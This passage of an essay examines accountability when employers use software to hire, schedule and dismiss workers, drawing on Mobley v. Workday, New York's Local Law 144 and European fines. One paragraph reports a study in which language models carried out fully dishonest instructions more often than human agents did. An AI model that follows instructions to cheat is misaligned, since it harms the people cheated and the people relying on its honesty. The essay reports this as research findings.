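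Protection for dissent is the hardest to verify. An employer can promise not to penalise reviewers who disagree with the software, as the Platform Work Directive requires of platforms, and still give them worse appraisals or less desirable shifts. An outsider can compare how reviewers with high and low override rates were treated, but those with high rates may also have been worse at the job. Judging reviewers' performance by how often they agree with the software is a bad sign. Requiring them to give reasons for approvals as well as overrides is a better one, because agreeing is then no longer easier than disagreeing.

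An employer can run a more direct test, adapted from the Washington experiment, by giving a random sample of files to a second reviewer who does not see the software's recommendation and whose answer does not affect the worker. If the regular reviewers agree with the software in 98 of 100 cases and the second reviewers in only 80, seeing the recommendation probably changes the outcome in about 18 cases. The test identifies the files that someone should examine again, but it does not show who was right.

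## Why firms gain, and lose, from unclear accountability

An employer could run these tests on its reviewers at little cost, but it may prefer not to see the results, because a firm can gain from leaving it unclear who is responsible for a decision. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies (2024) describes how organisations do this with "accountability sinks", arrangements that stop complaints from reaching anyone able to change a decision.

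### How an accountability sink works

In Davies's airline example, a gate attendant tells a passenger that their seat has gone to someone with more frequent flyer points. The attendant can't change this, and company policy doesn't let the passenger speak to anyone who can. The passenger can shout at the attendant or go home angry. *O "accountability sink"* (2024), a blog post that reproduces the passage, includes Davies's point that this benefits the managers who chose to favour frequent flyers, because they never have to deal with the anger their policy causes.

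According to Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on Davies's book, Davies thinks an accountability sink must stop affected people's feedback from changing how the system operates. A passenger can still complain, for example, but the complaint has no effect on the next flight.

Davies also proposes a "fundamental law" that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. This is too strong as a description of who gets blamed, because firms do discipline staff for results the staff could not have changed. It works better as a test of a complaints procedure. The human contact whom California's SB 947 requires employers to name could fail this test, because an employer can comply by naming someone who, like the gate attendant, cannot change the decision.

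Organisations need some such arrangements. An airline executive can't talk to every passenger who loses a seat, and if attendants could reassign seats freely, the loudest passengers would get them. Fixed rules protect staff from this pressure and customers from favouritism.

Some protection from blame also helps organisations learn. In 1991 an air traffic controller in Los Angeles cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting, and 35 people died. She soon told her supervisor what she thought had happened. Nobody punished her, and attention turned to problems such as faulty radar. A controller who expected to be prosecuted would have had a reason to say less. An accountability sink also spares people punishment, but it removes the explanation as well.

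A rule becomes an accountability sink when complaints about it never reach anyone who can change it. If the airline counted complaints about lost seats and had a manager review the policy every quarter, those complaints could still lead to a change, even if the attendant refused each passenger.

Software makes it easier to break the link between the people a decision affects and those who can change it. A gate attendant may hear that a passenger is travelling to a funeral and telephone a supervisor, but a program that ranks job applicants receives no such information from those it rejects. The people who wrote the program may also work for another company. A chatbot can answer complaints at almost no cost without being able to act on any of them. A Working Library describes this as an expansion of what large organisations already did. The same software could log every complaint, group those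 with a common cause and help a manager correct the rule for everyone, so a firm that uses it as an accountability sink has at least neglected an alternative.

### Experiments on delegation and blame

Davies's examples show that sinks exist, but not that people delegate in order to avoid blame. Laboratory experiments provide better evidence of this.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber, reports three experiments in which participants called principals repeatedly divided money between themselves and a recipient who had no say. Some principals chose the amount themselves, while others could hire an agent to choose it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. Principals didn't have to ask for a selfish division, because they could keep hiring agents who gave little away.

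Employers choose software in a similar way. A firm that renews its contract with whichever supplier cuts labour costs most can end up with harsh scheduling without asking for it. But real employers also choose software for its speed and accuracy, which the experiment did not include. The result therefore shows a possible motive, but not how common that motive is.

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether delegation also protects people from punishment. They put participants in groups of four. One person could either give everyone 5 points or choose an unequal split, with 9 points each for themselves and a second person and 1 point each for the other two. They could also let the second person decide. Afterwards, one of the two people who stood to lose from the unequal split could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

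Most of the punishment fell on whoever chose the unequal split. When the first person delegated the decision and the second person chose that split, the first person kept the 9 points and largely escaped punishment. People delegated more when punishment was possible, which suggests that avoiding it was a strong motive.

The experiment supports the gate attendant example quite well, except that the second person really did make the choice. It applies less directly to software, because the person who took the blame had earnings to lose and software has none. The blame might therefore return to whoever delegated the decision.

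*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2023), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. The participants, who included technology workers and a roughly representative sample of the public, were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Bigman and colleagues attribute this mainly to people seeing less prejudice in an algorithm.

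This would be more useful to a firm than shifting blame to an employee, because some of the blame would disappear. However, the participants were reacting to written scenarios, whereas jurors hear from both sides and a judge tells them what the law requires. Under some discrimination laws, a lawyer can also win without persuading anyone that the machine was prejudiced against women.

Delegating to a machine can also make people less honest in what they ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they only set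 the machine a goal between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

Language models also carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did. Instructions meant to prevent cheating reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may respond differently, but the change in what people asked for doesn't depend on the model.

Cheating a researcher out of a small sum is very different from mistreating an employee, but managers do often give software goals instead of rules. A manager who would hesitate to write "cut the shifts of anyone who takes sick leave" may readily ask software to cut labour costs by 8%, and the software may do so in much the same way. Requiring managers to approve explicit rules would make them somewhat less removed from such decisions, but it would also limit software that is valuable because it finds methods nobody thought of.

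### When nobody planned it

Somebody chose to delegate in these experiments, but responsibility can also become diffuse without anyone intending it. According to McCay's summary of an interview, *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, Davies says a system has no incentives of its own but does have "consistent patterns of response to stimuli". He takes this approach from Stafford Beer, a management theorist who argued that organisations make decisions distinct from their members' intentions.

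One of Davies's examples is Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about Dominion's voting machines after the 2020 US election. According to A Working Library, nobody at Fox seems to have explicitly decided to lie, but staff understood that they had to keep their audience. That account lets individuals off too lightly, since presenters and producers still chose what to broadcast. The lack of an explicit decision also did little to protect the company, which paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle the resulting lawsuit.

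The warehouse with the faulty scanner is a purer case of drift. An operations manager sets a target of 90 items an hour. A technician connects the scanners and keeps the default setting, which counts offline time as working time. The personnel department buys a feature that recommends dismissals, and the finance department cuts supervisors' hours. Each choice is defensible, but together they can lead to workers being dismissed because their scanner batteries failed, which nobody decided should happen.

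A complaint could turn this drift into a choice, because once the operations manager learns about the batteries, leaving the calculation unchanged is a decision that a court can ask about. If complaints never reach the manager, the firm still benefits from not knowing. Outsiders who want to distinguish intent from drift can therefore look at what a firm did after someone told it about a problem, and whether it had made problems hard to report.

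The distinction also affects the remedy. A manager who set up a sink on purpose may respond to the threat of punishment. If responsibility has drifted, there may be nobody thinking about the risk, and it may help more to assign one person to find out how the pieces work together.

### Mobley v. Workday

When companies divide a decision between them, it is even harder to tell who is responsible. The leading test of this in employment is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 and got none. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a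 rejection within an hour.

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers. Workday argued that anti-discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that Workday only sells software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent. The relevant federal laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If employers give Workday a task they have traditionally done themselves, such as rejecting applicants, Workday can be directly liable for how it does that task.

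Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know what the tool does, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the law doesn't cover the vendor, it appears nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

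The theory doesn't cover every software company. In *Algorithm as Agent*, a law review essay defending the theory, Chang explains that Lin would exclude a vendor whose program only filters applicants as the employer instructs, as a spreadsheet could. The difficult case is a vendor whose software makes recommendations that a recruiter reviews. Chang would treat that vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never override the software. This test resembles the EU's SCHUFA ruling and gives vendors a reason to want their customers' human reviews to be real.

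Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group regardless of intent, so they are well suited to harm caused by drift. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could choose to join.

Each side then turned out to depend on someone else for evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday didn't have to produce data about its customers' applicants, because Workday had no legal right to demand that data from the customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the customers had told the applicants' lawyers to get the data from Workday. So for a time Workday and its customers each pointed to the other, and the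 judge could only encourage everyone to cooperate.

Workday could also withhold the results of its own bias tests. The judge accepted that they were confidential legal advice, because lawyers had selected the data and the tests served a legal purpose rather than a business one. Workday could still publish a fact sheet mentioning that it tests for bias. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their tests too. This advice is sensible, but it could discourage firms from testing to improve their software, since the results of such tests may be harder to keep secret.

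The applicants' lawyers caused some of the delay. The court noted in its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that they had sought no evidence from Workday's customers despite having had a list of them since October 2025. Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

The case has nonetheless survived Workday's main legal objections. According to Law360's timeline, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin let claims under California law proceed in June 2026. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring age discrimination claims based on disparate impact.

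On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also argues that most people who joined the age group have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

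Workday's best argument concerns causation. The applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not, so their accounts can't show that the software made a difference. Comparing similar applicants' scores would be a better test, but the evidence for that has been hard to obtain.

More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates, or whether Workday in fact acted as an agent. The July 2024 ruling only assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. But after it, companies that sell screening software can no longer count on ending such a case by pointing out that they aren't the employer.

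Workday's position in court is also hard to reconcile with its advertising. The complaint quotes its website as offering to reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Customers value software that makes decisions for them, but courts treat it less leniently than software that makes none. In the Baltimore warehouse case, by contrast, Amazon found it useful to describe its system as automatic.

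### What the contracts say

The contract between a vendor and an employer determines much of this in advance. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling on applicant data almost entirely to the wording of Workday's standard agreement, under which the customer owns its content. That clause protects an employer's data from its vendor, but it also makes the employer responsible for producing the data if a court demands it.

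Software contracts commonly limit what the vendor has to pay, often to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose an employer pays $150,000 a year for screening software and a court orders it to pay rejected applicants $2 million. Under such a limit, the employer can recover at most $150,000 from the vendor. Some contracts also require the customer to indemnify the vendor, which means covering its losses from claims arising from how the customer used the software. The employer may then have to pay even if the applicants sue only the vendor.

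Vendors' usage rules can also shift responsibility to their customers. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. This accountability requirement in a private contract may well prevent some reckless uses. It also helps the vendor if something goes wrong, because an employer who skipped the review has broken the vendor's rules.

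None of this binds an applicant, who has signed neither contract. Chang therefore sees indemnities as harmless. On this view, the law holds liable whichever party really decides, and the companies then negotiate who bears the cost. This compensates applicants as long as one of the companies can pay, but it is less effective at preventing harm. If the employer always pays, the vendor has less reason to correct a model that the employer can't inspect.

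Lawyers at Duane Morris, on the firm's podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, advise employers to review their indemnities and their rights to audit a vendor's software. The right to audit does more for accountability. An indemnity reimburses an employer for a discriminatory rejection, but an audit may let the employer find out why the software rejected the applicant and prevent similar rejections.

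### Why clear accountability can suit a firm

A firm that delegates a decision usually remains liable for it. Air Canada was held liable for what its chatbot told a customer, and Lin's order likewise states that employers can't escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to a third party. Under agency law the vendor can also be sued, but that doesn't release the employer. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has gone further since October 2026 by expressly barring employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

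Automation can make a firm easier to sue. In 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women who worked for Walmart. Local managers had decided pay and promotion at their own discretion, and the court found no common policy linking those decisions. Software used across many decisions can be such a policy. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Lin found Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy", namely the use of Workday's recommendation system. The rules for age collectives are more lenient than those that defeated the Walmart claim, and Workday is now trying to show that its customers' settings differ too much for a group action. Still, a pattern of bias is easier to test for in one program applied to everyone than in the separate decisions of a thousand managers.

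The records that software keeps can also be used as evidence against a firm. If logs show that the software rejected older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, a lawyer can argue discrimination without an admission from a manager. But CDF Labor Law warns that if a firm keeps no records, a court or regulator may infer that the software had a discriminatory effect.

Executives also have their own reasons to want clear lines of responsibility. An accountability sink that shields them from customers' and workers' complaints also keeps them from learning about the business. If hiring software rejects the best applicants and they don't complain, the personnel director won't learn of the error from them, and correcting it takes longer if nobody knows who set the threshold. Amazon's attempt to stop warehouse managers from overriding its staffing software suggests that senior managers care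 a great deal about who controls decisions. But they may want control without having to explain themselves, so this incentive favours clear authority inside the firm more than explanations for workers.

Insurers could put more pressure on firms to make accountability clear, because they have to estimate what an error will cost. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. A firm without cover pays for its own mistakes, which gives it a reason to prevent them. An insurer that offers cover can ask for test results and the name of whoever is in charge of the system. Large customers can make similar demands through standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which requires organisations to assign responsibilities for managing AI.

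There is little public evidence yet that demands for accountability from insurers and customers have changed how employers treat workers. Insurers and customers mainly want to protect themselves, and an insurer has no reason to care about a wrongful dismissal that nobody will sue over. Naming a responsible person also does little for workers if that person has no real authority over the decisions.

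### Whether firms will keep people to take the blame

Some critics expect firms to automate work and keep a few people mainly as scapegoats. The writer Cory Doctorow argues that this could happen in hospitals, where one radiologist would approve an AI system's readings at high speed and serve as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for any cancer the system missed.

The argument is more persuasive for radiologists than for managers. A doctor has a licence to lose and can be sued personally for malpractice, so a doctor who signs off on a decision can take on some of the liability that others would otherwise bear. An American supervisor who approves a biased dismissal usually can't do this for an employer. As Lin explained in the order, the federal appeals court for the western states had already held that individual supervisors aren't liable under the main employment discrimination laws.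 The employer pays, and the appeals court expected this to make employers control their staff.

Human approval doesn't necessarily protect a firm from liability for a biased recommendation. Chang cites a Supreme Court case in which an employer could be liable for a dismissal influenced by a biased subordinate, even though someone else made the final decision. A court could apply the same reasoning to a biased program.

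A scapegoat is most useful to a firm when the dispute stays out of court. A supervisor can still take the blame inside the firm and in the press, because people readily punish whoever made the last choice, as Bartling and Fischbacher's participants did. But a supervisor who realises that this is their job has a reason to put every doubt about the software in writing, and those messages may later be evidence in court that the firm knew about the doubts.

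Firms also keep people involved for ordinary reasons, such as handling unusual cases, reassuring customers and obeying laws that require a human. A firm that only wants a scapegoat can save money by skipping real review, so signs of real review also indicate why the firm hired the reviewer.

### When avoiding accountability pays

Even without a lawsuit, a firm can lose money by ignoring complaints, because it bears part of the cost of its mistakes. Suppose the company that owns the warehouse dismisses 1,000 workers a year on its software's recommendation, 30 of them wrongly. Giving each worker a hearing first would cost $200, or $200,000 in all. If replacing a worker costs $5,000, the wrongful dismissals cost the company $150,000. The company would still save $50,000 by skipping the hearings, even if they would have caught every mistake.

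The calculation leaves out the workers' losses. If each of the 30 workers loses $8,000 in wages, they lose $240,000 in total, and the hearings would be well worth their cost counting everyone's losses. If the workers were skilled and cost $10,000 each to replace, the company's own losses would rise to $300,000, and it would have a reason to hold the hearings even if no law required them.

Firms therefore gain most from avoiding accountability when the people harmed are easy to replace and can't tell what happened to them. Rejected job applicants fit this description better than dismissed employees. Applicants seldom know that software scored them, each has lost only a chance of a job, and the firm can usually hire someone else. Small changes to shifts or pay are similar, because few workers would go to court over losing one good shift. SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal but leaves out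 hiring and scheduling, where firms have less reason to be careful.

The advantage shrinks when many people can combine small claims, as the applicants in Mobley are trying to do, or when the firm needs the information in complaints. It also depends on the firm's time horizon. A manager who expects to change jobs within two years may gain from a system whose legal costs arrive after five, even if the company loses. The manager need not plan to deceive anyone for this to happen, since they see the savings every month and may never hear about the errors.

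## Detection, lawsuits and penalties

The law can make careless decisions more expensive for an employer, but only if someone learns that the employer broke the rule, someone can act on it, and the consequences cost more than the employer saved. The chances at each step multiply. If workers notice one breach in ten, half of those who notice can bring a case, and three in ten of those cases succeed, the employer pays for only 1.5% of its breaches.

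New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software for hiring and promotion, is the best-documented example, because university researchers and state auditors have checked how it works.

### New York City's duty to audit hiring tools

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had the tool audited for bias within the past year, has published information about the audit, and has notified candidates or employees.

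An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The ratio is the share of the group's applicants that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires disclosure but sets no minimum ratio, and JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that employers need not act on the results. The law also does not require a human to make the decision.

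New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year could owe between $182,000 and $546,500.

The law's weak point is its definition of a covered tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP's rules apply the law only if an employer relies exclusively on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion, such as a recruiter's. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight is normally outside the law, and a false claim of equal weighting is hard to detect because applicants cannot see the weights.

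*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that two employers could use the same model and only one would have to audit it. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, the law at first covered most such tools, but its drafters narrowed it at a late stage. The word "primarily" in California's SB 947 leaves employers a similar choice.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

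For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They behaved like job seekers, spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

The researchers do not claim that about 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may have no covered tool. It may also be unaware of the law, waiting for an auditor, or keeping the results to itself. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

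The researchers then wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. This is the study's clearest evidence that the law changed an employer's behavior. It is less clear that applicants benefited, since the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

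The published audits looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the reason is not publicly known.

An employer whose audit shows a bad result has a reason not to publish it, because the audit can help a rejected applicant's lawyer and the employer may never be fined for withholding it. New York State's amended human rights law strengthens that reason, because an employer may have to show that a practice with a discriminatory effect is necessary and that no less discriminatory practice would work.

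Connecticut has tried to give employers a reason to test for bias. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that courts there may consider evidence of such testing when they judge a discrimination claim. An employer that finds and corrects a problem can use both facts in its defence.

### What the city missed

In a report published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help with technical questions.

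Complaints did not make up for this. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period. The auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Better call routing might not have produced many more complaints, because applicants would have to know that software had scored them, that the score had outweighed everything else, and that nobody had recently audited the tool before they had grounds to complain. *Null Compliance* adds that the law gives applicants no right to sue, so they depend on the department to act.

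Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring software, told SHRM that the law is "absolutely toothless". That is true of its enforcement, but not of its penalties or of DCWP, which used other rules to obtain an order for CMP Employment Agency to pay $2,266,500 in penalties and more than $979,600 in restitution. The order was part of a campaign against agencies that charge job seekers illegal advance fees. People who have paid an illegal fee know who took their money, whereas applicants rejected by an unaudited program usually know only that they didn't get the job.

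DCWP has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. DCWP could learn from a demonstration how a recruiter uses a score, which it cannot learn from a website.

Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

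The City Council has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees (New York City Council, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026). A bill introduced in May would create an office inside DCWP to handle complaints about AI (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 919*, 2026).

For hiring tools, these changes are mostly promises and added capacity. The mayor's first executive orders on consumer protection concerned hidden fees and subscriptions, as Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports. Employers now have more reason to expect an inspection, but under Local Law 144 they still decide first whether the law covers them.

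### Fines in Europe

European data protection authorities have fined companies for how their software manages workers. In June 2021 Italy's authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software scored about 19,000 riders to determine who could book shifts first. The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to riders or made sure that its results were accurate and fair. Riders also had no adequate way to contest a decision or get a person to intervene. The following month the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million for similar failings, which affected about 8,000 riders.

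In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho again, for €5 million. It had opened the case after press reports about a rider who died in a traffic accident during a delivery, and whose account the company then deactivated with a standard message. The case involved more than 35,000 riders, and the Garante again found that they lacked proper safeguards against automated decisions.

The two fines were about €137 and €143 per rider, possibly less than the cost of carefully reviewing one account closure. The Garante also ordered Foodinho to change its practices and, in 2024, banned it from processing riders' biometric data for facial recognition. Such orders can matter more than fines because a company cannot simply pay and continue the practice.

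France's authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in December 2023 for monitoring workers too closely through their handheld scanners. One indicator flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and others recorded pauses. The case concerned surveillance, not automated dismissal. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million, a far larger sum, in a case directly about automated dismissals.

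All these companies are well known, and a press report was enough to start one of the cases. A little-known warehouse subcontractor may reasonably think its chance of a fine is close to zero.

### When skipping a real review pays

A simple calculation shows how large that chance would have to be. All the figures in it are illustrative, apart from the $500 penalty, which is the amount in SB 947. Suppose that a real review of a dismissal takes a manager four hours at $50 an hour, or $200, and that a token review takes five minutes, or about $4. Skipping the real review then saves $196. With a penalty of $500, skipping it pays unless the chance of a penalty exceeds

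$196 ÷ $500 ≈ 39%.

Labour regulators are unlikely to catch 40% of breaches when the employer holds the evidence. At the 1.5% chance in the earlier example, the expected penalty is $7.50.

Other consequences lower the threshold. The table adds each of them to the $500 penalty separately, and then all of them together.

| What the employer faces if caught | Total cost | Chance above which real review is cheaper |
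|---|---|---|
| $500 penalty alone | $500 | 39% |
| Penalty and reinstatement, with $2,000 of disruption | $2,500 | 7.8% |
| Penalty and $3,000 of lost reputation | $3,500 | 5.6% |
| Penalty and $8,000 in damages for lost wages | $8,500 | 2.3% |
| Penalty and a private lawsuit, with $40,000 in legal costs | $40,500 | 0.5% |
| All of these | $53,500 | 0.4% |

The private lawsuit changes the result most. At a 1.5% chance of being caught, it is the only single addition that makes the real review cheaper. The right to sue can also raise the chance of being caught, because a worker no longer has to wait for an official to act.

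Legal costs are a blunt deterrent, though, because an employer has to pay its lawyers even if it wins. If workers sued careful and careless employers equally often, and each case cost the same to defend, legal costs would give employers no extra reason to review a machine's decisions. They encourage review only to the extent that a real review, with records to prove it, prevents a lawsuit or ends it early.

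The table assumes that the employer owes lost wages as damages whenever it skipped the review. If it owes them only when the dismissal was also wrong, which is true of 3% of cases, damages add an average of $240 instead of $8,000, and the threshold falls only to about 26%. An employer whose software is usually right could then still find it worthwhile to skip the review. A rule that invalidated every dismissal made without a real review would deter far more.

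Reinstatement costs this employer relatively little, but it gives the worker the job back and reverses the dismissal the manager wanted. According to the text on CalMatters, SB 947 will also let California's Labor Commissioner order temporary relief while investigating, which might help a worker who cannot wait months for a result. The figure for reputation is the least reliable in the table, because a famous retailer could lose far more than $3,000 over one case and an obscure subcontractor could lose nothing.

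Making the real review cheaper also helps. If a one-hour conversation with the worker is enough in most cases, skipping it saves only $46, and the threshold under the $500 penalty falls from 39% to about 9%. Employers could then reserve the four-hour review for workers who dispute the record.

An official can also examine many decisions at once. Suppose a company skips 1,000 reviews and saves $196,000. If one inspection exposes all of them, the company owes $500,000. The threshold is still 39%, but it now refers to the chance of one successful inspection rather than the chance of catching each dismissal. An authority that inspects every large warehouse every two years could exceed it if its inspectors can recognise a token review and penalise every violation since their last visit.

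### Officials, workers, unions and works councils

Local Law 144 relies on one public department, but other enforcers know different things. The table compares them.

| Enforcer | What it is best placed to notice | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public officials | Patterns in a company's logs | Inspect, demand records, fine, order changes | Limited staff and other priorities |
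| Individual workers | Mistakes in their own record | Complain, and sue where the law allows it | Cost, fear of retaliation, little knowledge of the system |
| Unions | The same mistake in several workers' cases | Bargain, file grievances, support lawsuits | Many workplaces have none |
| Works councils | A planned dismissal or a new monitoring system | Question the employer and object beforehand | They exist only in some countries and workplaces |

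A dismissed warehouse worker may know that a scanner's battery failed on Tuesday, but not that the same fault affected 40 colleagues. An inspector with the logs could see the 40 gaps in scanning activity, but might not know what caused them. A union that represents several of the workers could link the gaps to the battery fault, and could pay for an expert or a lawyer.

Collective agreements in the United States commonly require just cause for dismissal and let the union take a dispute to an independent arbitrator, who can order reinstatement with back pay. The worker doesn't need to persuade a regulator that the case is important. But most American private-sector workers have no union, and a union with many grievances may not pursue every one.

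German works councils, which employees elect, can act earlier. Before every dismissal, an employer must give the council the reasons and hear its response; otherwise the dismissal is void. The council must also agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. In the warehouse, the council could ask the worker about the low picking rate before the dismissal.

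This design greatly reduces the detection problem. Nobody has to measure how heavily the manager relied on the software, because the duty applies to every dismissal. The employer also risks having to keep the worker and pay the missed wages, which is a much stronger deterrent than $500. But the council usually cannot veto a dismissal, and an inexperienced or intimidated council may not object to a bad one. Where there is no council, the worker must find another way to challenge the decision.

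A worker can also have a right on paper but no one to enforce it, as couriers do in EU countries that have not yet written the Platform Work Directive into national law.

### Records and the burden of proof

A burden-of-proof rule like the one in SB 947 changes who loses when the evidence is missing. In the earlier example, three in ten cases against employers that had skipped a review succeeded. If the employer had to prove that the review was real, perhaps eight in ten would succeed, and the overall chance of a penalty would rise from 1.5% to 4%.

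A notice that tells workers about the software affects an earlier step, whether they notice a breach. If half of the workers noticed it, instead of one in ten, the chance of a penalty would rise to 20%. That is still too low for a $500 penalty to make a real review cheaper than skipping it, but far above the 2.3% that would be enough if the employer also owed lost wages for every skipped review. Employers may therefore still skip reviews if legislators require good notices and put the burden of proof on employers but keep the penalty small.

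Placing the burden of proof on the employer achieves little if a court accepts a manager's general assurance that someone looked at the case. It is much more effective if the employer has to produce records from the time of the decision, including the software's recommendation, the data behind it, the evidence the reviewer consulted and the reasons for the outcome. Recording dates and times makes it harder to write a convincing file after a complaint arrives. The law also has to count missing records against the employer. Otherwise, a firm that expects its records to be damaging will keep as few as possible.

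Record-keeping could also reduce null compliance in New York. The city could require every employer that uses scoring software in hiring to file a short statement saying whether the law covers the tool and, if not, why. DCWP would then have a list of companies to inspect, and an employer that misdescribed its process would have made a false statement that an official could check. An employer could still stay outside the law by giving its software a little less weight.

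Another approach is to require a good reason for the dismissal, whether a person or software proposed it. *NYC Council Ignores Retirees, Home Care Workers on Last Day of Session* (Wishnia) reports that New York's City Council passed legislation in December 2025 that prohibits ride and delivery apps from firing workers without good cause. The following month, the council overrode former mayor Eric Adams's vetoes of several bills, including one for app-based drivers (DCWP, 2026). Under a good-cause rule, a driver doesn't have to show how much the software contributed to the dismissal, and a company that can offer only an unexplained score will have difficulty justifying it.

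### Employers' case against private lawsuits

Employers object that private lawsuits would punish paperwork errors rather than bad decisions. Suppose a café chain with 200 employees uses scheduling software that also counts missed shifts. The chain dismisses someone after a careful review, but puts the required notice in the dismissal letter instead of a separate message. The mistake harms nobody, but if the worker could sue over it and a defence cost $40,000, the chain might pay $15,000 to settle a claim it would probably win. It might then stop using the software and rely on a manager's memory of who missed which shift again, which could be less accurate and less fair.

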